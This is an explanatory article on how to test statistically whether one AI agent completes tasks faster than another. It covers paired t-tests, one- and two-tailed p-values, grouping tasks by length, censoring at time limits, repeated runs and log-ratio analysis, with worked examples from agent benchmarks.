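# Testing whether one AI agent is faster than another on small groups of tasks

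## What is compared when two agents are timed on the same tasks

Developers of AI agents often want to show that a new agent works faster than an older one. The usual method is a timing comparison, in which an evaluator gives both agents the same tasks, records how long each agent takes on each task, and runs a statistical test on the times. The older agent serves as the baseline. The arithmetic is short, but deciding which claims the result supports takes longer and depends on a few ideas from the statistics of small experiments.

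An AI agent is an AI model that developers have set up to plan, reason and use tools repeatedly until it reaches a goal. The tools may include memory, a web browser or a computer's mouse and keyboard, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a user wants to change the line spacing in a document, a chatbot explains where the menu is, while an agent opens the document, finds the paragraphs and changes the setting, one step at a time.

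### What completion time measures

Completion time runs from the start of a task until the agent finishes or the evaluator stops it. Agents spend most of it planning and checking their actions. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two computer-use agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. Planning took 53% of S2's time and 75% of GTA1's. Most of the rest went to checking. S2 reviews whether its last action worked, and GTA1 uses another model call to choose among several candidate actions. Mouse clicks and keystrokes took less than 2% of either agent's time. On one task, creating a user account with access to a single folder, S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. GTA1 needed 54 steps and almost twice the time, so comparing step counts would have missed nearly all of the difference.

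The total also includes time that has little to do with an agent's design. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, counts tools' running time as part of an agent's delay and notes that delays can vary greatly with hardware. Two agents' times are comparable only if both ran under the same conditions.

An agent can succeed often and still be slow. In *ComponentBench* (2026), agents solved most of the tasks, but the fastest configuration took 3.7 times as long as a matched human reference and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. An agent can also look fast because it gives up early. To check for this, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) repeats its comparison on only the tasks that both humans and agents completed. The agents took 88.3% less time than the human workers on those tasks, compared with 88.6% less in the full comparison.

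### Why both agents get the same tasks

Agents were several times slower than humans in *ComponentBench* but far quicker in the study of human work. The two studies used different agents and different tasks, and a completion time means little unless we know which task was timed.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses an exam to illustrate the problem. Suppose one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's. The second candidate may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. If both had taken the same exam, the ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

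Three invented phone tasks show how much this matters for times. The paired difference is the new agent's time minus the baseline's on the same task, so a negative number means the new agent was faster.

| Task | Baseline | New agent | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on dark mode | 40 s | 30 s | −10 s |
| Copy a recipe from a website into a note | 150 s | 155 s | +5 s |
| Find a restaurant, book a table, add it to the calendar | 410 s | 370 s | −40 s |
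| Mean | 200 s | 185 s | −15 s |
| Standard deviation | 190 s | 172 s | 23 s |

The standard deviation measures how far the values in a column typically lie from their mean. Times differ by hundreds of seconds between tasks, but only by tens of seconds between agents. If the evaluator had timed each agent on a different set of tasks, one extra restaurant booking in either set would have outweighed a 15-second saving. Subtracting one agent's time from the other's on each task removes whatever made that task long for both.

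The formula for the variance of a difference (variance is the standard deviation squared) shows where the gain comes from. With N for the new agent's time and B for the baseline's:

Var(N − B) = Var(N) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(N, B)

The last term contains the covariance, which measures how much the two agents' times rise and fall together across tasks. For the three tasks, the sum is 29,575 + 36,100 − 2 × 32,575 = 525, and its square root is the 23 seconds in the table. Ignoring the pairing would drop the covariance term and give a variance of 65,675, or a standard deviation of 256 seconds.

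*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that evaluators comparing two language models analyse the differences question by question and not just compare the two averages, a point statisticians had long known. If both models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, this pairing removes a fraction r of the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.) Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models of the time on popular tests. Wang later estimated that, on a 164-question coding test, a gap had to be about 11 percentage points to reach the usual standard of significance in an unpaired comparison, and about 8 in a paired one.

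Those figures are for right and wrong answers. The invented times have a correlation above 0.99 because the tasks differ so much in length. Real agents' times are less closely correlated across tasks, and an evaluator who uses only tasks of similar length has already removed much of the shared variation. Pairing will therefore usually help less than it does in the table.

Pairing is now a standard recommendation, though *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, still describes the uptake of statistical methods as uneven. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) uses pairing to compare two agent systems, including only tasks for which both have usable results and averaging repeated runs before forming the pairs.

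The subtraction works only if the two agents faced the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment designed to have one agent work on an original code repository and the other on a transformed copy. The pairing was invalid because the tasks differed, even though they had the same label.

### The vocabulary of the test

A mean saving of 15 seconds on three tasks might reflect a faster agent or chance. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the new agent has no true advantage. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, use a one-sided form, in which the two systems are equal or the older one is better. For timed tasks, this means the true mean difference in time, new minus old, is zero or above.

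The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true difference. A paired t-test, the common test for the mean of paired differences, gives a p-value of 0.19 for the three tasks. If the agents were equally fast on average, and the test's assumptions held, about one such experiment in five would favour the new agent at least this strongly. This does not mean there is a 19% chance that the agents are equally fast, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that they are.

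The p-value of 0.19 is one-tailed, so only results in favour of the new agent count as extreme. A two-tailed test also counts equally strong results in favour of the baseline, which doubles the p-value to 0.37. Either test is legitimate, but the evaluator has to choose before seeing the times. Picking the matching tail after seeing which agent won halves the p-value without adding any evidence.

The standard error measures how much the mean difference would vary if the evaluator repeated the experiment with fresh tasks of the same kind. It equals the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which here is 23/√3, or about 13 seconds. Without pairing it would be 148 seconds. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, using a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For the three tasks,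 the mean saving is 15 seconds, but the interval runs from a saving of 72 seconds to a loss of 42, so reporting only the mean would hide how uncertain it is.

A false positive occurs when the test declares the new agent faster although it has no true advantage. If evaluators accept any p-value below 0.05, each test of two equally fast agents has a 5% chance of a false positive. Bad data collection can raise that chance well above 5%. Jarmak ran two configurations of a coding system once each, and one led by 0.054 points, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. After three runs per configuration, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task was zero. The initial advantage on that task came from one unusually poor baseline run. Jarmak measured scores, but times would be distorted in the same way if a baseline agent got stuck on a pop-up window once. Pairing does not prevent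 this, because the difference is calculated from the bad run.

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. Suppose the new agent's true average saving is 15 seconds and the true standard deviation of the savings is 23 seconds. A one-tailed test on three tasks at the 0.05 threshold would then detect the saving about one time in five. A large p-value from such a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agents are equally fast.

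### Task length and the meanings of "robust"

Even a precise average can mislead. Suppose a new agent is 20 seconds faster on each of ten short tasks and 70 seconds slower on each of two long ones. Its mean difference is −5 seconds, so it is faster on average but a poor choice for long tasks. Jarmak notes that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large reversals, or from each system doing better on different tasks.

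The difference in speed between two agents is likely to depend on task length. Agent S2 looks up relevant past experience once, at the start of each task. Abhyankar and colleagues found that this took between 0.7% and 8.9% of the total time, depending on the application. A step that takes a fixed amount of time makes up a larger share of a short task. Late steps can also take three times as long as early ones, because at each step the agent sends the model a history of all the earlier steps. A change that lets an agent skip steps may therefore save little time on a short task and a lot on a long one.

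Evaluators sort the tasks by length into groups, such as short, medium and long, and test each group separately. In *AppAgentX*, Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this for a smartphone agent. They ran a one-tailed paired t-test in each of three groups and took the small p-values as support for the agent's robustness.

"Robust across task lengths" can mean at least four things:

- The any-group claim is that the new agent is faster in at least one length group.
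- The all-groups claim is that it is faster in every length group tested. It may be much faster in one and barely faster in another.
- The equal-effect claim is that the saving is the same, or nearly the same, at every length. The evaluator has to specify whether that means the same number of seconds or the same percentage, since an agent can rarely manage both.
- The generalisation claim is that the advantage would hold on new tasks, with other models, or under other conditions.

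Dror and colleagues formally distinguish the any-group claim from the all-groups claim, for language software tested on several datasets. Showing that a system is better on at least one dataset requires evidence against the hypothesis that it is better on none, while showing that it is better on all of them requires evidence against every individual null hypothesis, which is a far stricter standard. Small p-values in every length group are evidence for both claims. If only one group has a small p-value, the any-group claim needs a correction for the number of groups tested.

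Two groups of tasks can have the same p-value but different time savings, because a p-value depends on the size of the saving, how much it varies and the number of tasks. For example, ten short tasks with a mean saving of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 8 seconds give a p-value of about 0.04. Ten long tasks with a mean saving of 90 seconds and a standard deviation of 144 seconds give the same p-value, although the mean saving is eighteen times as large. To learn whether the saving changes with task length, an evaluator has to compare the savings directly.

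Generalising beyond the tested tasks requires evidence about how they were chosen. For accuracy scores, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) separates performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance across the broader universe of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the broader one. A paired t-test treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. If the evaluator picked them by hand, or picked tasks that suit the new agent's shortcuts, a small p-value is not reliable evidence of a difference across that pool. If every run used the same underlying model and the same kind of phone, the times can't show how the advantage would change with another model or phone.

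## Grouping the tasks, timing the runs and forming the pairs

A paired t-test needs one paired difference per task. Before calculating these differences, an evaluator has to decide how to measure a task's length, where to divide the length groups, when and on which machines to run the agents, and what time to record for an agent that never finished. Any of these decisions can turn a large p-value into a small one.

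### What makes a task long

An evaluator can measure a task's length by the number of steps an expert needs, the time a person needs, or the number of steps one of the agents took.

Counting an expert's steps is simple. Someone who knows the software does the task once, and the evaluator counts the clicks and keystrokes. The count doesn't depend on either agent, but a single click counts as much as a long stretch of reading.

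Human time captures the reading, though it is often a rough estimate. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, had two annotators per task each choose a range such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". It took the midpoint of each range and, where the annotators disagreed, the geometric mean of the two midpoints. A task rated 10 to 30 minutes by one annotator and 2 to 5 hours by the other would be recorded as about 65 minutes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, had a person complete each of 153 everyday online tasks in the same recording environment as the agents, which gives a measured time for every task. Either way, human time is only a guide to how long an agent will need. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

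The evaluator already has the agents' own step counts in the logs, but these counts change with the agent's settings. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it could take one action per step, and 161 on the same tasks when it could send several actions at once.

A more serious problem is that sorting tasks by an agent's own steps or time is circular. Suppose two agents both average 100 seconds on each of 45 tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds from run to run. An evaluator runs each agent once per task, sorts the tasks by the baseline's time and cuts the list into thirds. The "long" third contains the tasks on which the baseline happened to be slow, so its average there is about 122 seconds, while the new agent's is still about 100. The new agent therefore appears to save about 22 seconds on long tasks, and a one-tailed t-test on those 15 tasks would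 typically give a p-value of about 0.001. On the "short" third, the new agent appears about 22 seconds slower.

Real tasks differ in length, which weakens the effect. If the true lengths had a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the false saving on long tasks would be about 7 seconds. An evaluator can remove this effect of luck by sorting the tasks by their times in baseline runs that are not used in the comparison. Tasks on which the baseline reliably gets lost will still look long, although another agent might finish them quickly.

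Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped tasks in this circular way in *AgentRewind*. Their system lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint after a mistake, and they compared it with a baseline that carries on. They sorted 82 engineering tasks by the median number of model and tool calls in three baseline runs, then cut the list into thirds separately for each model. The rewinding agent's lead in success rate was modest on the short third and much larger on the other two. But a baseline run ended only when the agent succeeded or when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement, so a long run can mean that the baseline was stuck, which is when going back to a checkpoint ought to help most. The result is good evidence for their conclusion that rewinding is particularly useful when ordinary execution takes a long time, but weaker evidence about tasks that are long for every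 agent. Because each model had its own cut points, the same task could also count as short for one model and long for another.

If the claim is about task length, it is better to group tasks by human time or expert steps, even when these measures are rough. A rough measure puts some tasks in the wrong group, but the mistakes don't favour either agent.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Medical statisticians have argued about cut points for decades, because doctors like to sort patients into groups by blood pressure or tumour measurements. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that grouping can help to present data, especially in tables, but point out that the analysis itself doesn't need it and that the simplicity has a cost. A group boundary treats a 44-minute task and a 46-minute task as different in kind, and a 46-minute task and an 89-minute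 task as the same. (An evaluator can avoid this by treating length as a continuous variable.)

An evaluator who wants groups should fix the boundaries before examining the data, which matters more than exactly where the boundaries fall. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, considered three groups of equal size a reasonable choice, partly because three can reveal a trend that isn't a straight line. Using familiar cut points instead makes it easier to compare studies. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, splitting at the median or another percentile chosen in advance does not introduce bias.

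Here is what can happen otherwise. Twelve invented tasks, in order of human time, have these paired differences in seconds:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +6 | −4 | +9 | −7 | +3 | −5 | +8 | +10 | −9 | −14 | −6 | −11 |

An evaluator who had planned to call the last six tasks "long" gets a mean saving of about 4 seconds and a one-tailed p-value of 0.21. An evaluator who looks at the row first will notice the run of negative numbers at the end. Calling only the last four tasks "long" raises the mean saving to 10 seconds and lowers the p-value to 0.005. Both definitions sound sensible in a write-up, and a reader who sees only the second cannot know about the first.

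Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, described a systematic version of this, in which researchers try every possible boundary and report the one with the lowest p-value. This raises the false-positive rate from 5% to around 40%, and a reported p-value of 0.002 becomes about 0.05 after correction for the search. In one breast cancer study, correction raised the p-values for two tumour measurements from 0.0224 and 0.0028 to 0.29 and 0.06. The same inflation affects an evaluator with a dozen tasks, though it would probably be smaller because there are fewer boundaries to try than with hundreds of patients.

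Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to use groups of unequal size. *OSWORLD 2.0* divides its tasks at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of human time, and again at the 85th. Its annotators chose times from a fixed list of ranges, so many tasks had identical times, and tasks with identical times have to stay together. The first three cuts alone would have left 38 tasks in the group with the longest times, compared with 27 in an even quarter. The fourth cut split those 38 into groups of 21 and 17.

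| Human time | Tasks | Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | Solved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to under 90 min | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to under 137 min | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to under 163 min | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 to 360 min | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This adjustment is much safer than the one in the twelve-task example because the reason for it depends only on the tasks' human times. The developers could have made the same cut before running any agent. An evaluator who makes this kind of adjustment should report the reason, as the developers did.

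### Keeping the conditions equal

Pairing removes differences between tasks, but not changes in conditions between one agent's runs and the other's. Suppose an evaluator runs the baseline on every task in the morning and the new agent in the afternoon, when the model provider's servers are busier and everything takes 10% longer. On tasks that average 200 seconds, this adds about 20 seconds to the new agent's times, more than cancelling the 15-second saving in the earlier phone example. Adding more tasks won't help, since the delay affects all of them. If the evaluator had run the agents in the opposite order, the new agent would have gained an advantage of about 20 seconds from the difference in server load, which the t-test can't separate from a real difference in speed.

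Most evidence on how much conditions matter comes from studies of success rates. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The company's engineers varied only the computing resources, keeping the Claude model, the surrounding software and the tasks the same. They tested six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's recommended memory and processing power to no limit. Under strict enforcement, the system killed a task's container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) as soon as the container exceeded its allocation.

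Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate did not change significantly between strict enforcement and three times the resources (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the resources, success rose faster than errors fell, and the total gain from strict enforcement to no limit was 6 percentage points (p < 0.01).

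The extra memory had started to change which strategies worked. On a task that involved fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large set of data-science packages. With tight limits, the container ran out of memory during the installation. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, without the packages. The effect was smaller in a second experiment on 227 SWE-bench coding problems with 10 attempts each, where five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

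None of these figures is a completion time, but times are probably at least as sensitive, because slow servers lengthen every run, while they lower a success rate only if the delay makes an agent fail, for instance by pushing it past a time limit. Anthropic also reported that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it had not measured this formally, probably because the delay in reaching the model changes with traffic. It advised running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days.

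For a timing comparison, both agents should also run at each of those times. The simplest design is to interleave them. The evaluator tosses a coin to decide which agent goes first, runs both on the first task, one straight after the other, and then does the same for the next task. If each agent is to run five times per task, the evaluator completes one round of all the tasks before starting the next, ideally on another day. A slow afternoon still adds noise, but it affects both agents about equally.

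The coin toss also keeps caching from consistently favoring one agent. The first agent to attempt a task may leave behind downloaded pages or installed packages, and the model provider may keep a processed copy of a prompt that both agents share. If the baseline always goes first, these could speed up the new agent's runs. Evaluators can clear some caches. For example, Zhang and colleagues started every run with a fresh browser profile. But evaluators can't clear the provider's caches, so the order still needs to be random.

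Some settings that are harmless in a test of success distort a test of speed. *OSWORLD 2.0* ran many environments in parallel, moved to larger cloud machines when a task needed them, sent all web traffic through a proxy and inserted a 3-second pause after each action. Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 single actions per task, so the pauses alone added about 16 minutes. An agent that did the same work in half as many actions would appear to save about 8 minutes of pauses, but users of a product without the pause would not see that saving. An evaluator who needs such a pause should report it, and can subtract it from both agents' times.

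Software also changes between runs. A provider may update a model under the same name, and a benchmark's maintainers may correct a task or redesign a test website. *OSWORLD 2.0* warns that scores are comparable only within one official release, which fixes the exact versions of the tasks, websites, code and machine images. All its published experiments used release v2026.06.24. Zhang and colleagues used live websites, where nobody can fix the version, and acknowledged that exact reproduction isn't guaranteed. Baseline times from an earlier paper are a poor substitute for new ones, particularly on live sites, because if a site has changed since then, the two agents did not face the same task.

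### Repeated runs and the unit of analysis

An agent often takes different paths through the same task, even under identical conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). The share of tasks solved on a single attempt varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text the model produced, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Like Anthropic's experiments, this study measured success, not time. But two strategies for the same task will rarely take equally long,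 so a single timing is an unreliable basis for comparison.

The remedy is to run each agent several times on each task, average each agent's times on that task, and then subtract one average from the other. Each task contributes one paired difference, regardless of the number of runs.

The tempting mistake is to pair up the individual runs and count every pair as a separate observation. Suppose an evaluator has 6 tasks and runs each agent 5 times on each. The new agent is 12 seconds faster on average. The saving varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and between repeated run pairs on the same task with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The variance of a task's average difference is then

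20² + 10²/5 = 420,

which gives a standard deviation of 20.5 seconds. Dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 8.4 seconds. The variance of a single run pair is 20² + 10² = 500, and an evaluator who treats all 30 pairs as independent divides its square root, 22.4 seconds, by √30. The t-value is the mean difference divided by the standard error.

| Analysis | Observations | Standard error | t | One-tailed p |
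|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each task, then pair | 6 | 8.4 s | −1.4 | 0.11 |
| Treat every run pair as independent | 30 | 4.1 s | −2.9 | 0.003 |

Both rows use the same data. The second row would be right if the 30 pairs had come from 30 different tasks, but they came from only 6. If those 6 happen to suit the new agent, running them again will favor it again.

Extra runs reduce only the part of the standard error that comes from variation between runs. With unlimited runs on the 6 tasks, the standard error would fall from 8.4 to 8.2 seconds. Doubling the tasks to 12, with 5 runs each, would lower it to 5.9 seconds.

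Wang, however, split the variance of paired differences in accuracy into the same two parts and found that the part from repeated runs was typically larger. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from the runs. Averaging many runs would be well worthwhile in such a case. Times may not follow the same pattern as accuracy, so an evaluator should estimate both parts from a small pilot before deciding whether to add tasks or runs.

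Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) followed the averaging rule in *BIABench*, where they tested agents on 16 microscope image analysis tasks. They ran each agent three times per task, averaged its score within each task, and only then averaged across tasks. The repetition was necessary because in 40% of agent-task combinations, the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed by more than 0.2 between identical runs. Variation between runs accounted for six times as much variance as the choice of agent. For completion times, they reported the median of the three runs, which limits the effect of a single run that went badly wrong. Either the mean or the median can be right for a timing comparison, provided that the evaluator chooses before seeing the times.

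Zhuang and colleagues also ran every configuration three times on all 82 tasks. They calculated a success rate for each pass and reported the mean and standard deviation over the three passes, which avoids counting 246 runs as 246 tasks. With the model GPT-5.4, the baseline solved 62.2% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the rewinding agent solved 87.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2. But those standard deviations measure only how much the result changes when the same 82 tasks are run again, not how much it would change with 82 other tasks of the same kind. For a single pass with a 62.2% success rate, the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of about 5 points. The gap of more than 25 points is convincing even with an error of that size, but a gap of 4 points could be due to which tasks happened to be in the benchmark, even though it would look solid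 next to the published standard deviations.

### Failures and timeouts

So far every run has had a completion time. In practice agents fail, and the evaluator needs a rule for those runs.

Comparing times only on tasks that both agents solved keeps failed runs out of the comparison, but it can leave very few pairs in a group. Suppose there are 15 tasks in each group, and each agent solves 90% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. If the two agents' successes are independent, both succeed on 81% of the short tasks and 16% of the long ones, which leaves about 12 short pairs but only 2 or 3 long pairs. Agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, so there may be more long pairs than this, but there can't be more than 6, because each agent solves only 6 long tasks. These are also likely to be the easiest of the long tasks, which makes them a poor sample of the group.

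On the hardest benchmarks, no pairs remain in the long group. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* results above, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 solved any of the 17 tasks in the longest bin. Even in the shortest bin, they solved only 5 and 6 of the 25 tasks, so at most 5 pairs could remain.

The selection also depends on who decides what counts as solved. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model as the judge and checked its verdicts against a human reviewer's on all 153 tasks. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs, the human passed 13, and the two agreed on 85% of the tasks. That sounds respectable, but 85% agreement leaves 23 disagreements, and 10 plus 13 is 23. The judge and the human did not pass a single run in common. A timing comparison restricted to solved tasks would have used completely different tasks depending on whose verdicts the evaluator trusted. (For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed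 51 runs and the human 53, with 47 in common.)

Keeping every run creates different problems, as the times in *ClawBench* show. *ClawBench* gave each agent 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) per task. The table gives durations in seconds, and a timeout is a run that reached the limit without passing.

| Model | Success | Timeouts | Median, all runs | Passing runs | Failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
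| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 17.0% | 593 | 698 | 540 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 48.4% | 1,734 | 1,089 | 1,829 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 35.3% | 931 | 646 | 1,066 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3.9% | 196 | 437 | 188 |

GPT-5.4 had by far the lowest median time of the four across all runs, and it was also below the human median of 266 seconds. It was fast because it gave up, with a median of four browser tool uses per run and only 10 of 153 tasks solved. Nearly half of GLM-5's runs ended at the limit, and nobody knows how long they would have taken without it. GLM-5's median of 1,734 seconds therefore mostly reflects the limit Zhang and colleagues set.

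Failed runs lower the average time for some agents and raise it for others, so no single correction for them would suit every agent. Among these four models, failing runs were shorter than passing ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and longer for the other two. In the microscopy study, Pan and colleagues found that runs scoring below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs scoring at least 0.5.

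A time limit also shrinks the measured differences between agents. If the baseline needs 50 minutes for a task and the new agent needs 35, a 30-minute limit means both are recorded as 30, and the saving is lost. If the new agent needs 25 minutes, a true saving of 25 minutes is recorded as 5. Statisticians call times cut off at the limit right-censored, meaning that the true value is known only to be above the recorded one. Censoring mostly affects the long group, so it can make an advantage that grows with task length appear constant or even shrinking. Pan and colleagues marked every median that included a run stopped at the limit, so readers can at least see which medians are affected. It would be better to set the limit high enough that few runs reach it. If that costs too much, a limit of, say, ten times each task's human time would spread the censoring more evenly across the groups than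 one limit for every task.

Without a limit, a run can hang indefinitely. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time or steps, and had to intervene four times when a command was waiting for keyboard input that would never come. They killed the blocked process and ran the task again from the start.

Another option is to record every failure as if it had used the whole time allowed. An agent then gains nothing by quitting early, and no task drops out. Applied to the table above, with each model's typical passing time used for all its successes, this gives GPT-5.4 an average of about 1,710 seconds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1,430, reversing their order. But most of each average now comes from failures recorded at 1,800 seconds, so the comparison mostly measures how often each agent succeeds and only slightly how fast it is. The size of the gap also depends on the time limit. If the limit were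 an hour and no further runs succeeded, the gap would grow from about 280 seconds to about 760.

It is best to report success alongside time, separately for each length group. The evaluator counts the tasks that both agents solved, only the new agent solved, only the baseline solved and neither solved, and gives the time difference for the tasks both solved. In the example with a 40% success rate, the expected counts for the 15 long tasks are 2.4, 3.6, 3.6 and 5.4, so a claim about speed on long tasks would rest on two or three of them. Repeating the analysis with failures recorded at the time limit is a useful check. If the new agent is faster in both analyses, the rule for handling failures matters little. If it is faster only on the tasks both solved, it may be quick when it succeeds but fail more often, and users may well prefer the slower agent.

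Evaluators also need to separate an agent's failures from failures of their own infrastructure. Pan and colleagues retried a run once if the infrastructure failed, for example because a container didn't start, and excluded the run if that happened again. They never retried a run because the agent crashed, timed out or submitted nothing. Without a rule like this, an evaluator can easily rerun the new agent after a bad run but keep the baseline's bad runs.

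An agent will often solve a task on some runs and fail it on others. Zhuang and colleagues tested 656 combinations of task, strategy and model three times each. All three runs had the same result in 490 of them, and the other quarter or so had mixed results. An evaluator could count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in most of its runs, and average the times of the successful ones. That favours an agent whose slow attempts tend to fail, because those attempts drop out of its average. Requiring success in every run avoids this but discards more tasks, probably long ones most of all. The evaluator should choose one of these rules before the first run and apply it to both agents.

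## Computing the paired one-tailed t-test and its alternatives

Once every task has one paired difference, the t-test takes a few lines of arithmetic. The evaluator also has to choose a scale (seconds or percentages), a type of test, and one or two tails. With a small group of tasks, these choices can change the p-value by a factor of ten, as the eight invented tasks below show.

| Task | Baseline | New agent | Difference | New ÷ baseline | Log of ratio |
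|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 s | 34 s | −6 s | 0.85 | −0.163 |
| 2 | 52 s | 47 s | −5 s | 0.90 | −0.101 |
| 3 | 61 s | 50 s | −11 s | 0.82 | −0.199 |
| 4 | 75 s | 66 s | −9 s | 0.88 | −0.128 |
| 5 | 90 s | 70 s | −20 s | 0.78 | −0.251 |
| 6 | 110 s | 95 s | −15 s | 0.86 | −0.147 |
| 7 | 150 s | 160 s | +10 s | 1.07 | +0.065 |
| 8 | 240 s | 130 s | −110 s | 0.54 | −0.613 |

The new agent was faster on seven of the eight tasks. On task 8 it saved more time than on all the others together.

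### From eight differences to a p-value

The test statistic is

t = mean difference / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of tasks. The denominator is the standard error, so t is the number of standard errors between the mean difference and zero.

The eight differences add up to −166 seconds, so their mean is −20.75 seconds. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 9,643.5. Dividing by n − 1 = 7 gives 1,377.6, and the square root of that is s, 37.1 seconds. The standard error is 37.1/√8 = 13.1 seconds, so t is −20.75/13.1 = −1.58.

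If the differences were normally distributed around zero, t would follow a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, here 7. This curve has heavier tails than the normal curve because s is an estimate that can easily come out too low in a small sample, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. The one-tailed p-value is the area under the curve below −1.58, which is 0.079. The normal curve would have given 0.057. With eight tasks, t has to be below −1.895 for p to be below 0.05, so this result is not significant at the 0.05 level. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52 seconds faster to 10 seconds slower.

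The calculation assumes that the differences are roughly normal and that the tasks are independent. The times themselves don't have to be normal, because the test uses only the differences. The baseline's times, for example, are mostly short but range up to 240 seconds. The normality assumption matters less with many tasks, because averages of many values tend towards a normal distribution even when the values themselves aren't normal, but eight tasks are too few to rely on this.

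Independence fails when several tasks are versions of one another. If five of the eight tasks involved the same hotel booking form, and the new agent had a shortcut for that form, the five savings would be closer to one observation than to five. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of configuration tasks, groups its tasks into 14 families that share a workspace, so its significance test treats each family as a block. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a change to the software around a coding model with and without grouping tasks. On one benchmark, the change raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, with p < 0.0001 when each task counted separately. The increase was no longer significant after Lewis averaged within each code repository and corrected for six tests. The second analysis had far fewer observations, so it could miss a real effect, but the first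 probably overstated the amount of independent evidence.

### Seconds or ratios

The difference in seconds between two agents tends to grow with task length. An agent that is 15% faster on every task saves 6 seconds on a 40-second task and 36 seconds on a 240-second task. When task lengths in a group vary widely, the longest tasks therefore dominate both the mean and the standard deviation of the differences.

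The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the new agent's time by the baseline's on each task, taking the natural logarithm, and running the same t-test on the logarithms. On the log scale, halving the time (−0.69) and doubling it (+0.69) average to zero. The plain ratios, 0.5 and 2, average to 1.25, which would suggest a slowdown.

For the eight tasks, the mean log ratio is −0.192 and the standard deviation is 0.193. The standard error is 0.068, t is −2.81 and the one-tailed p-value is 0.013. Exponentiating the mean gives a time ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.97, so the new agent typically took about 17% less time.

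The same data give a p-value of 0.079 in seconds and 0.013 in ratios. Most of the difference comes from task 8. Its saving is 5.5 times the next largest in seconds but only 2.4 times on the log scale, so it inflates the standard deviation much less on the log scale.

The two analyses also test different claims. Suppose a new agent takes 10 seconds instead of 20 on each of nine short tasks, and 400 seconds instead of 200 on a tenth. Its time ratio is 0.57, an apparent saving of 43%, but the ten tasks together now take 490 seconds instead of 380. The total matters to someone who pays for computing by the minute, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether the agent is proportionally quicker on a typical task.

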